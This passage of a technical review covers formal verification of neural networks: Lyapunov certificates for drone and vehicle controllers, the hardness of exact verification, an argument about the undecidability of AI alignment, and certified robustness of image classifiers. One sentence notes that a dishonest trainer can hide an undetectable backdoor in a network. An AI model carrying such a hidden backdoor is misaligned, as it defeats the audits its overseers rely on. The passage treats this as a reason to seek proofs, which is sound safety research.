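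By the same arithmetic, the headline gains in volume are much smaller gains in width. A region with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is, on average, about 1.6 times as wide in each direction, and one with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is about 1.9 times as wide. Nearly doubling the range of tilts and speeds from which a drone provably recovers would be useful, but "164 times" makes the improvement sound larger than it is.

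A certified region may also be much smaller than the region where the controller works. The proof for Yang and colleagues' lidar controller covers less than one part in 100,000 of its box, but in their simulations the controller steered the drone to the right height from most of the box. An operator who used the controller only where it is certified would give up nearly all the states it can apparently handle.

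### Larger regions, weaker guarantees

Several groups have since tried to enlarge the region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do so without retraining. Once their verifier has certified a box, they check successive rings around it and extend the region as long as the condition holds. They tested this, along with their structured Lyapunov functions, on the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, each of which has two variables.

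Li and colleagues obtained the largest regions of attraction by volume. They used a theorem by Zubov, which describes the exact region of attraction with a function that is 0 at the goal, stays below 1 inside the region and approaches 1 at its edge. They trained a network to approximate this function, and the program uses its running estimate of the edge to pick training states from both sides. With only states from inside, nothing in training would push the region to grow, and with only states from outside, the region could collapse towards the goal. The program also widens the training box to include the paths of simulated runs that reached the goal, so nobody has to guess the right box in advance.

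On the full-state drone, the resulting region is on average about 150,000 times larger than the one from CT-BaB, or roughly seven times as wide in each direction. But that figure compares a region without a full proof to one with a proof. The team works in continuous time, where the Lyapunov condition multiplies the slope of V by the velocity of the system, and linear bounds handle products badly. What they could establish weakens as the number of variables grows:

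- For the two-variable systems and the four-variable cart-pole, they have a formal proof that the system enters a small set around the goal and stays there. It took under four seconds for each of the two-variable systems and 21 hours for the cart-pole.
- For the six-variable drone, 58 hours of computation proved only that the system never leaves a certain set once it starts there. The evidence that it approaches the goal is a gradient search that found no violation.
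- For a drone in three-dimensional space, with twelve variables, the gradient search often still found violations. The team simulated over a million trajectories instead, and all of them converged.

Kong and colleagues make a similar trade for ten variables. They drop the cells and fit the last layer of the certificate to a million random states, which takes about a minute and a half. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with near certainty, the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of states, as weighted by the sampling. The certificate then gives a probability of success above 99.99%, but only if the conditions also hold on that last 0.013%. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that violations there can't be ruled out. Errors as small as the ones planted in SoundnessBench would easily fit within that fraction.

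### One small proof for many vehicles

When a large system consists of many copies of a small one, the proof can stay small. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) applies this to platoons of vehicles and teams of robots. A single Lyapunov function for a whole platoon would need every vehicle's state as an input. With two variables per vehicle, a platoon of 50 would have 100 dimensions, far too many for the methods above.

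They instead give each vehicle its own function Vᵢ and let its condition refer to nearby vehicles only. Take two vehicles that satisfy

rate of change of V₁ ≤ −2V₁ + 0.5V₂

rate of change of V₂ ≤ −2V₂ + 0.5V₁

V₁ can rise for a while if V₂ is more than four times as large, as when a car has to brake for the one in front. Adding the two lines shows that the sum V₁ + V₂ still falls at a rate of at least 1.5 times its value, so both vehicles settle. For a larger group, the coefficients form a matrix. The entries that link different vehicles must not be negative, and every eigenvalue must have a negative real part, which can be checked with a standard calculation. A second set of functions, called barrier functions, keeps the vehicles from colliding.

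Each vehicle responds to a limited number of neighbours, so the verifier's problem is the same size for a long platoon as for a short one. Zhou and colleagues train the controllers and certificates on a small system and transfer them to larger ones whose parts have the same local structure. This keeps verification from getting harder as the number of variables grows, but only for systems made of similar parts that each affect few others. A single drone's six variables all affect one another, so there is no smaller system with the same structure to train on first.

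### The PVTOL error

A proof covers only the region that someone gives the verifier, and that region can be wrong. In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported a verified controller for the PVTOL aircraft. They meant to check all states whose largest coordinate, ignoring signs, lay between 0.1 and 1, which is the whole box except for a tiny cube around the goal. Yang and colleagues later found that the code used the smallest coordinate by mistake. It therefore skipped every state in which any of the six coordinates was below 0.1, including every state where the aircraft is level. This left out 47% of the box (1 − 0.9⁶).

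Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023. Yang and colleagues then found that the corrected version could no longer complete its training on this system. The states missing before the correction were apparently the hard ones. The problem was solvable, since CT-BaB later produced a PVTOL controller whose proof took 16 seconds.

Li and colleagues describe a similar flaw in two earlier continuous-time methods. The controllers didn't give the right command at the goal, so the goal wasn't a resting point and the claimed guarantee was unsound. In all three cases, people had set up the problem incorrectly, and a sound verifier doesn't protect against that. Other researchers found the errors by reading the code and the definitions, which is practical when the specification is a few lines long.

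### Simulation and hardware

None of the controllers from Shi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Kong and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues ran on a physical machine in the reported experiments. Even the lidar readings are simulated, using a formula that computes distances from height and tilt. The drone proofs in the first table assume that time advances in steps of a hundredth of a second, that the mass is known exactly and that there is no wind. Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty only about the initial state, not for noise during the run.

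Two of the newer methods relax these assumptions. Kong and colleagues include random disturbances in the equations, and Zhou and colleagues make their verification condition strict enough to allow for errors in the model. Both methods still require knowing how large the disturbances or errors can be, which only measurements on a real machine can establish.

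## Can a finished network be proved safe afterwards instead?

An auditor can test a finished network or try to prove something about it. Well-known results show that tests miss rare failures and that exact verification can take impossibly long, but these results prove less about any particular network than people sometimes conclude.

### What a clean test record shows

If a network fails in an unknown fraction p of the situations it meets, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires three million trials without a failure.

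*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Earlier certification work ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every encounter had gone well and all were independent, the results would still be consistent with a failure rate of two in a million, or two failures a year for a fleet with a million encounters a year. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient to rule out faults in a neural network.

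The 3/n limit also applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the trials. A network that fails in one random encounter in a million will fail every time an adversary arranges that encounter, and will fail often if changed circumstances make it common. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI base much of their case for proofs on this weakness. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor (a secret way to change a network's output) that no efficient test will find.

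### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can quickly search for a violation. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, so each ACAS Xu network, with 300 units, has about 10⁹⁰.

A cleverer method might avoid going through them all, but Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3SAT, someone has to make every clause in a list true, where a clause might be "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate that clause:

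1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

If all three are false, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. A network that adds up m such clauses can reach a total of m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the network can reach m would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

The construction has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1, since setting a, b and c each to 1/3 would also give 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired a flaw in how the original proof handled this. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

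A network assembled from logic puzzles may be too contrived to matter in practice. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that a little randomness in the weights doesn't remove the difficulty. But training doesn't produce weights at random, so we still don't know how hard trained networks usually are to verify.

Verification also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), simple brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible method in terms of how running time grows with input dimension. This fits experience in control, where proofs start to require heavy computation at six or eight variables. The paper's suggested remedies include training techniques that guarantee efficient verification, as well as special architectures. Both are forms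 of design for verifiability.

For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the results are worse. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, a simpler kind of transformer that takes in a text and either accepts or rejects it. They asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. For one idealized class of encoders, with no limit on the length of the text, this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. It stays undecidable even when the encoder's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the text.

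Capping the length of the text makes the question decidable, and so does fixing how many bits each number uses. Deployed models have both limits, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them directly. But the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard for encoders with fixed-width numbers, so no algorithm can be fast on all of them. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their undecidability result doesn't rule out incomplete methods, and most fast verifiers are incomplete.

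### Melo and colleagues' case for guarantees by architecture

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, extend the argument from neural networks to programs in general. They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. The argument then runs as follows:

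1. Suppose a verifier V could take the code of any model and always decide correctly whether the model is aligned.
2. Build a model M′ that contains V and a copy of its own code, and that begins by running V on itself.
3. If V returns "aligned", M′ produces an output that the judge rejects. If V returns "misaligned", M′ produces only outputs that the judge accepts.
4. V is wrong about M′ in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

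This is an instance of Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Melo and colleagues stress that the result concerns arbitrary models. Engineers can instead start from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. For example, an ordinary feedforward network always finishes running, because it has a finite number of layers and each needs a fixed amount of computation. They conclude that alignment should be guaranteed by the architecture rather than imposed afterwards on an arbitrary model.

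Melo and colleagues' main example is a filter that runs the judge on each output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. In a simple case, a classifier's confidence score should lie between 0 and 1, and a function at the end clips the network's output to that range. The filter works only if the model always finishes, and a language model that an agent program calls in a loop may never finish. They therefore want such systems to have a built-in limit, such as a counter that forces a final state after a fixed number of steps.

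The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the one Melo and colleagues draw. M′ defeats the verifier by running it, which a feedforward controller with a few dozen units can't do. Melo and colleagues point out that if a network's input has L bits, an auditor could in principle run the judge on all 2ᴸ inputs. With five 32-bit inputs, that means about 10⁴⁸ runs, which is infeasible in practice but not impossible in the sense of Rice's theorem. They acknowledge that any real computer is finite, but reply that checking it would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking. This objection is about how much computation checking takes, which varies a great deal from one network to another.

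The filter also doesn't depend on how the model inside it was trained. Melo and colleagues write that it suits any model that is guaranteed to finish running, so an engineer could put it around an already trained network that nobody can verify. The example is a good argument for designing the surrounding system, but it doesn't show that the network itself has to be designed for a proof. The main difficulty in practice, they acknowledge, moves to the judge. They also concede that the stock answers may make the system less accurate, and that their paper restates established theorems without adding empirical evidence.

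### Auditing a particular network

A worst-case result applies to a whole class of networks, but an auditor has to verify only one of them. The controllers that Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues certified also belong to classes with hard worst cases. Their training succeeds by steering towards networks in the class that are easy to verify, and a network trained without that aim may happen to be easy to verify too. But being easy to verify doesn't make a network useful, since the easiest controller to analyse is one that gives the same command in every state.

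The ACAS Xu networks are a good test because engineers built them to save memory. They trained 45 networks, taking up less than 3 megabytes in total, to reproduce a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes that mapped sensor readings to advice. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on one network and others on most of them. Of the 171 resulting checks, 130 produced a proof, 36 produced a counterexample and 5 timed out.

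Some of the successful proofs show that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Two such properties were each proved for 42 networks, taking between 5 and 11 minutes per network on average. A property about distant, slower aircraft took far longer, about 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks where the proof succeeded.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the same property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The team later judged these violations acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. Auditing a finished network can therefore still lead to changing it.

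The program had to search far fewer than 10⁹⁰ combinations, because once it had fixed the state of about 10% of the units, tighter bounds often settled all the others. However, it uses rounded arithmetic, so its results are not strictly sound. The ten properties also concern single pieces of advice, and none implies that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. A proof of that would have to include the motion of both aircraft, as a Lyapunov proof includes the physics of a pendulum.

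### Units that settle themselves

A result by Sälzer and Lange helps explain why such searches can be quick. They proved that verification takes polynomial time when the number of nonlinear units stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. A ReLU unit that is active throughout the region being verified, or inactive throughout it, behaves linearly there. Such a unit is called stable, and the verifier doesn't need to check both its states.

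Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have more stable units. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead presents VeriStable, a verifier that looks for stable units in an existing network without changing it. VeriStable relies on the fact that a unit that is unstable over the whole region may become stable once the search has fixed the states of a few others.

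One example is a network with four hidden units, each either active or inactive, which gives 16 combinations of states. Initial bounds put the input of one unit between −0.16 and 0.9, so it could be in either state. A more careful calculation raises the lower limit to 0, which means the unit is always active and 8 combinations remain. The verifier then considers the two states of another unit separately. The bounds already prove the property when that unit is inactive, so the verifier only has to continue searching the cases where it is active.

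VeriStable also runs branches in parallel and sometimes restarts its search. With all these changes, it solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier Duong and colleagues built it on. This figure doesn't isolate the contribution of stable units, but it shows that better verifiers can make many more networks practical to verify without retraining.

### Relaxing the certificate instead of the controller

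The stability proof needs a Lyapunov function. If the usual kind is hard to find for a finished controller, an auditor may be able to use a less demanding kind. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) try this in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to keep a running penalty low.

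Such training often also produces a value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state. It resembles a Lyapunov function in that the cost is zero at the goal and tends to be high far away from it. But training normally discounts the future by multiplying a cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is below 1, so the value function can rise at some steps even when the controller works.

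Long and colleagues therefore require V to fall only on average over the next M steps. If x₁ to x_M are the states that follow x, the condition is

(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) / M < V(x),

where the weights σ are not negative and average at least 1. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, V could go from 1 up to 1.5 and then down to 0.7. The left side is (0.6 + 1.12)/2 = 0.86, so the condition holds, although V rose at the first step. The average can be below V(x) only if V is lower than V(x) in at least one of the M states. The same argument applies again from that state, and so V eventually approaches zero.

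A one-variable example shows how much this can help. The system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) doubles its distance from the goal at every step without control. The controller that minimizes the discounted sum of x² + u² stabilizes it exactly when γ is above 1/3. Earlier conditions, based on an ordinary Lyapunov function, could prove this only for γ above 0.81. The two-step version proves it for γ above 0.63, and this threshold approaches 1/3 as M grows. At γ = 0.7, the controller nearly halves the distance at each step, so the system is stable, but the earlier conditions are too strict to prove it. These proofs don't require changing the controller.

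For nonlinear systems the team adds a correction network to the value function and trains a further network to choose the weights, again without changing the controller. They tried this on two standard simulated tasks:

| System | Training methods of the controllers | Steps ahead (M) | States sampled | States that met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% |
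| Cart-pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

PPO, SAC and TD-MPC are widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. The cart-pole controller trained with PPO failed from some starting states. The pendulum's motor is so weak that the pendulum has to swing back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top. Earlier methods could usually verify such a controller only near the upright position, but here the condition held at every sampled state across the full range of angles and speeds.

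The paper describes these controllers as certified, but it only tested their certificates on samples. If the samples were independent, the 3/n rule allows violations on up to 0.03% of the pendulum's states and 0.0003% of the cart-pole's. The team also excluded a small ball around the goal, because controllers trained this way often settle near the goal instead of exactly on it. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN only on controllers trained jointly with their certificates, and looked at most three steps ahead. To look 15 steps ahead, the verifier would have to bound 15 successive passes through the controller and the physics, each adding some slack. Long and colleagues list formal verification of trained neural policies, together with learned weights and certificates, as an unsolved problem. Their nonlinear results make it more plausible that finished controllers have certificates, but nobody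 has yet proved these certificates valid.

### Copying a network into a simpler form

An older approach replaces the network before attempting the proof. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which distils a trained network into a decision tree that selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the system's state. VIPER lets the tree control the system, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, adds these examples to the training set, and trains a new tree on the enlarged set. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences. A verifier can then work through the tree's branches, each of which covers a simply described set of states.

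The team produced a tree for cart-pole that is provably stable and one for a toy version of the video game Pong that provably never loses. Both performed as well as the networks they copied. The proofs apply only to the trees, not to the networks, so an operator has to deploy the tree instead of the network. VIPER uses the original network to train a second controller, whose form the designers chose so that they could verify it. It also needs a state that a few meaningful variables can describe, such as the position and speed of a ball, since a tree of questions about individual pixels would quickly become unmanageable.

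## Does the strategy carry over to image classifiers?

Training image classifiers with the proof in mind also makes them far easier to verify. But researchers prove less about classifiers than about controllers, and the networks lose accuracy on anything harder than handwritten digits.

Nobody can write down which of all possible images show a cat, so no specification covers the whole input space. Researchers instead prove local robustness, which means that the classifier's label for a given test image stays the same as long as none of the image's brightness values changes by more than a limit ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright. The usual test sets are MNIST (grey handwritten digits, 784 values per image), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 values) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 categories, 12,288 values).

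A Lyapunov proof covers every state in a region, while a robustness proof covers only small changes to one image. Researchers therefore attempt such a proof for many test images and report certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network labels correctly. For a new image, a verifier can prove that small changes would not alter the label, but not that the label is correct.

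### Unstable units and branching

Verifiers for controllers cut the input region into boxes. For an image with 784 pixels, halving each pixel's range once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, which is too many to check, so verifiers for image networks usually branch on the ReLU units instead. Stable units need no branching, but the verifier may have to try both states of every unstable one. Duong and colleagues point out that image networks such as ResNets can have tens of thousands of units.

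What matters is the number of unstable units more than the size of the network. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 units, of which 100 need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 units that all do. They wrote a training loss to reduce that number. For each unit, the training program uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the unit's input. The unit is stable when l and u have the same sign, which makes their product positive. A penalty based on the sign alone would be flat except for a sudden jump, and training would get no direction from it. Xiao and colleagues use a smooth version:

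−tanh(1 + lu)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Suppose a unit's input ranges from −0.5 to 2. Then lu = −1 and the penalty is 0. If training raises the whole range by 0.4, the penalty falls to −0.64. Raising it by another 0.2 gives a range from 0.1 to 2.6, where the unit is stable and the penalty is −0.85.

Interval arithmetic is loose, so the program also penalizes some units that are in fact stable. But it never misses an unstable one.

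### Xiao and colleagues' experiments

The team started from adversarial training, in which the program attacks each training image and trains the network on the altered version. This makes a network hard to fool but not easy to verify. They then added further steps one at a time. These are the results on MNIST with ε = 0.1:

| Training (each row adds a step) | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
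|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Removal of very small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Removal of units that rarely switch | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The verifier had an hour per image for the first row and two minutes for the others. The team checked only 100 images for the first row, so the 19% is rough, but the jump to 82% is far too large to be due to the small sample.

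Most of the gain came from the second row, where a penalty pushes many weights towards zero. A weight of zero drops out of the equations that the verifier has to solve. Engineers already use this penalty for other purposes, and here it lowered accuracy by less than a fifth of a point. The stability loss then made verification 4 to 13 times faster, depending on ε. When that loss counted for more in training, the network had 16% as many unstable units as without it and verification was 65 times faster, but test accuracy fell by one point.

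The stability loss reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27% but cut test accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share that survived a strong attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%. The truly robust share lies between the share proved robust and the share that survives attack, so it was between 7% and 31% before the change and between 20% and 27% after it. The network may therefore have become less robust even though more images were proved robust.

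Larger networks were again harder to verify. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a bigger network trained with the stability loss survived slightly more attacks than the small one (93.25% compared with 92.05%), but the verifier proved only 59.60% of images robust, compared with 80.68% for the small network.

### Stability without bounds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, aim for the same effect without computing bounds during training. For each training image, their program searches the allowed changes for the one that most alters the hidden layers' response, measured by the angle between the lists of unit inputs for the original and changed images. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that angle. When the angle is small, most units' inputs keep the same sign, so those units stay in the same state.

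They compared four training methods on an MNIST network with 1.9 million weights. All four networks trained for ε = 0.3, and these are the results at ε = 0.2, with two minutes per image:

| Training | Test accuracy | Survived attack | Stable units | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.3% | 95.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| TRADES, a variant of it | 99.1% | 96.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% |
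| Stability loss | 99.3% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Behaviour consistency | 99.0% | 96.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% |

The four networks have similar accuracy and hold up similarly under attack, but the verifier can prove something about nearly half the images for one of them and almost nothing for the others. This is good evidence that training can make a network easier to verify without changing its behavior much. The stability loss did poorly, but that result is less conclusive because Liu and colleagues trained that network themselves and may not have found its best settings.

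At ε = 0.3 the verifier did not prove any images robust for any of the four networks, although over half the units in the behaviour-consistency network were stable. Combining the last two methods worked much better. The verifier then proved 88.5% of images robust at ε = 0.2 and 38.9% at ε = 0.3. Accuracy was half a percentage point lower than with the stability loss alone.

### What certified training costs

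Certified training, which minimizes a certified bound on the loss, gives the strongest results on harder images. The newer methods combine that bound with adversarial training, and some also train a student network to learn from a teacher that has the same architecture but has had only adversarial training. The loss in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) has two parts. The first compares the student's output on an attacked image with the teacher's output on the original, and the second is a bound from interval arithmetic.

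| Images and ε | Teacher, standard | Teacher, attacked | Student, standard | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

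The verifier can now prove robustness for almost every image on which attacks fail. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, verified accuracy is less than a percentage point below accuracy under attack. But at this setting the student mislabels nearly half of the unaltered photographs in a ten-category task, and its standard accuracy is 20 points below the teacher's.

Melis and colleagues found that the teachers' certified accuracy was about zero, but they tested only ten images per task. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 500 images. On CIFAR-10, the teachers reached 1.2% at 2/255 and 0% at 8/255, while the students reached 64.4% and 35.8%. On TinyImageNet, however, the teacher reached 17.4%, more than half of the student's 32.6%. So when the allowed changes are very small, an auditor can sometimes prove a fair amount about a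 network that wasn't trained for verification.

Accuracy keeps falling as the images get more varied. On ImageNet images from 1,000 categories, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method averages 28.6% standard accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255.

The best method depends on how much standard accuracy the designer will give up for certified accuracy. De Palma's student networks have higher standard accuracy than those of Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (81.6%) and on TinyImageNet (43.8%), but slightly lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, the network's architecture mattered more than the training loss. SortNet, an older network whose architecture prevents its outputs from changing faster than its inputs, has the highest certified accuracy (40.4%) in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

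Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods at a single setting. They tuned four methods across the whole range of trade-offs and raised both accuracies on TinyImageNet by about two points over earlier work, so the figures in the table may no longer be the highest. They also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every result on CIFAR-10 got worse, so published figures are too optimistic. At 8/255 they found little progress since plain interval training appeared in 2018. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain interval training still reaches 35.3%, half a point below the method Melis and colleagues propose.

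### The paradox of certified training

Training on the loosest bound often gives the highest certified accuracy, even though a tighter bound lets a verifier prove more about a given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound at ε = 0.3. They scored the tightness of each kind by how much it could prove about an ordinary network. Training with interval arithmetic, which had the lowest score (0.73), gave 86.8% certified accuracy, while training with CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation that had the highest score (3.36), gave 70.2%.

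The trouble must lie in how real training searches for weights, not in what tight bounds can certify. If one bound is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every image that the looser bound does, for any weights. The best weights for the looser bound would therefore do at least as well under the tighter one, so a perfect training program would never lose by switching to the tighter bound.

Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties that make the search harder, neither of which interval arithmetic has. First, some tight bounds are discontinuous. To bound a ReLU unit from below, CROWN uses the line 0 when the unit's input range extends further below zero than above it, and the line x otherwise. The unit's lower bound is therefore 0 for a range from −1.01 to 1, but −1 for a range from −1 to 1.01. A tiny change in the weights can cause this jump, and the gradient on one side contains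 no information about the other. Second, some bounds are continuous but sensitive, meaning that they depend on the weights so nonlinearly that the gradient at one point poorly predicts their values a short step away.

The explanation fits the measurements, but the properties are hard to test separately because modifying a bound to improve one often made another worse.

Designers have mostly worked around the paradox by training on loose bounds and verifying with tight ones. Many recent training losses aren't valid bounds, since they mix in results from attacks that may have missed the worst case. The guarantee still holds because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

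### Limits of interval and convex relaxations

Even a perfect training program could only find networks that exist, and for some functions no ReLU network has exact bounds. Take the larger of two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1. A network can compute it as

x + ReLU(y − x)

The result is never above 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, because it lets x be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. A convex relaxation, which encloses each unit's graph in a shape without dents, can lower the bound to 1.5. The tightest such shape for this unit has the upper edge 0.5(y − x) + 0.5. Adding x gives 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which is largest when x and y are both 1.

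Rewriting the network can reduce this slack but never remove it. In 2024 Baader and colleagues proved that, for a class of functions that includes this one, no ReLU network allows a relaxation that treats each unit separately to compute exact bounds on every box. Salman and colleagues had found the same weakness in practice in 2019. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that such relaxations allow, but most of the gap between the inputs that attacks could break and those that could be proved safe remained.

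According to Jovanović and colleagues, Baader and colleagues proved a more hopeful theorem in 2020, that networks certified by interval arithmetic can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, and the network may be enormous or training may never find it. The choice of network also depends on the tolerance. In 2021 Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed that for any network classifying just three points, interval arithmetic cannot prove some true robustness claim about those points.

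All of these limits apply to bounds computed without branching. If a verifier treats y > x and y ≤ x as separate cases in the example, each case gives exactly 1. The theory therefore doesn't limit what a complete verifier can prove, but even a well-designed network may need some branching, which can take too long on large networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids this computation because it does not analyze the network's weights. In the version Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the labels stay the same.

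Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, above one half. No change to the image can then alter the winner if its length is below

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The formula comes from the worst case, which Cohen and colleagues proved is a network that gives the winning label on one side of a flat boundary and another label on the other. Moving the cloud a distance r straight towards that boundary lowers the winning label's share from p to exactly one half.

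The system can only estimate p by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and r is about 3.8σ. An auditor whose tests found no failures uses the same arithmetic, but can't control which situations the network will meet once deployed. For the noisy copies, the designer chooses the noise, so the samples come from exactly the distribution that the guarantee depends on.

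Each vote takes one run of the network, whatever its size or architecture. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of full-size ImageNet pictures against changes of length up to 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by putting a publicly available denoising model in front of a publicly available classifier, without retraining either.

This result can't be compared directly with De Palma's 14% on shrunken ImageNet pictures, although it looks far better, because the two guarantees cover different changes. A full-size picture has 150,528 numbers. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about a third of one brightness step. A change that moves every number by a full step, which ε = 1/255 allows, has length 1.5 and falls outside the guarantee. Smoothing covers a much larger change to a single pixel, though. For changes to every pixel at once, Kumar and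 colleagues proved in 2020 that the certifiable ε shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs when the noise added to each is independent.

Even so, smoothing shows that a guarantee doesn't require a network with special internals. The designer has to build a voting system around the network, and the guarantee belongs to that system, so an operator who runs the classifier alone has no guarantee. Jovanović and colleagues note that the extra computation at every use rules smoothing out for some applications. The network still affects how much the system can certify, because a classifier that handles noise badly gives its winning label a small majority and therefore a small radius, which is why Carlini and colleagues needed the denoiser.

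The claim still holds in a narrower form. On CIFAR-10, researchers who want a proof without sampling error can still prove almost nothing about networks trained only to resist attacks. Smoothing also doesn't replace a Lyapunov proof. It could show that a controller choosing among a few commands would make the same choice if one reading of the state were slightly off. But it would have to sample again for the next reading, and making the same choice despite small errors doesn't imply that the system reaches its goal.

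## Which conditions that hold in control fail for open-ended models?

The proofs for pendulums and drones depend on six conditions. Shi and colleagues state some of them as assumptions, and the rest come with the benchmark systems. An open-ended model, such as a language model that answers any question or an agent that uses one to operate a computer, doesn't fully meet any of them. For some conditions, the statement to prove is clear, but at the scale of these models the verifier is too slow or its bounds are too loose, so better tools might help. For others, nobody can yet write down what the verifier should prove.

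| Condition in control | Open-ended model or agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The specification fits in one line | "Harmless" has no complete formal definition | Kind |
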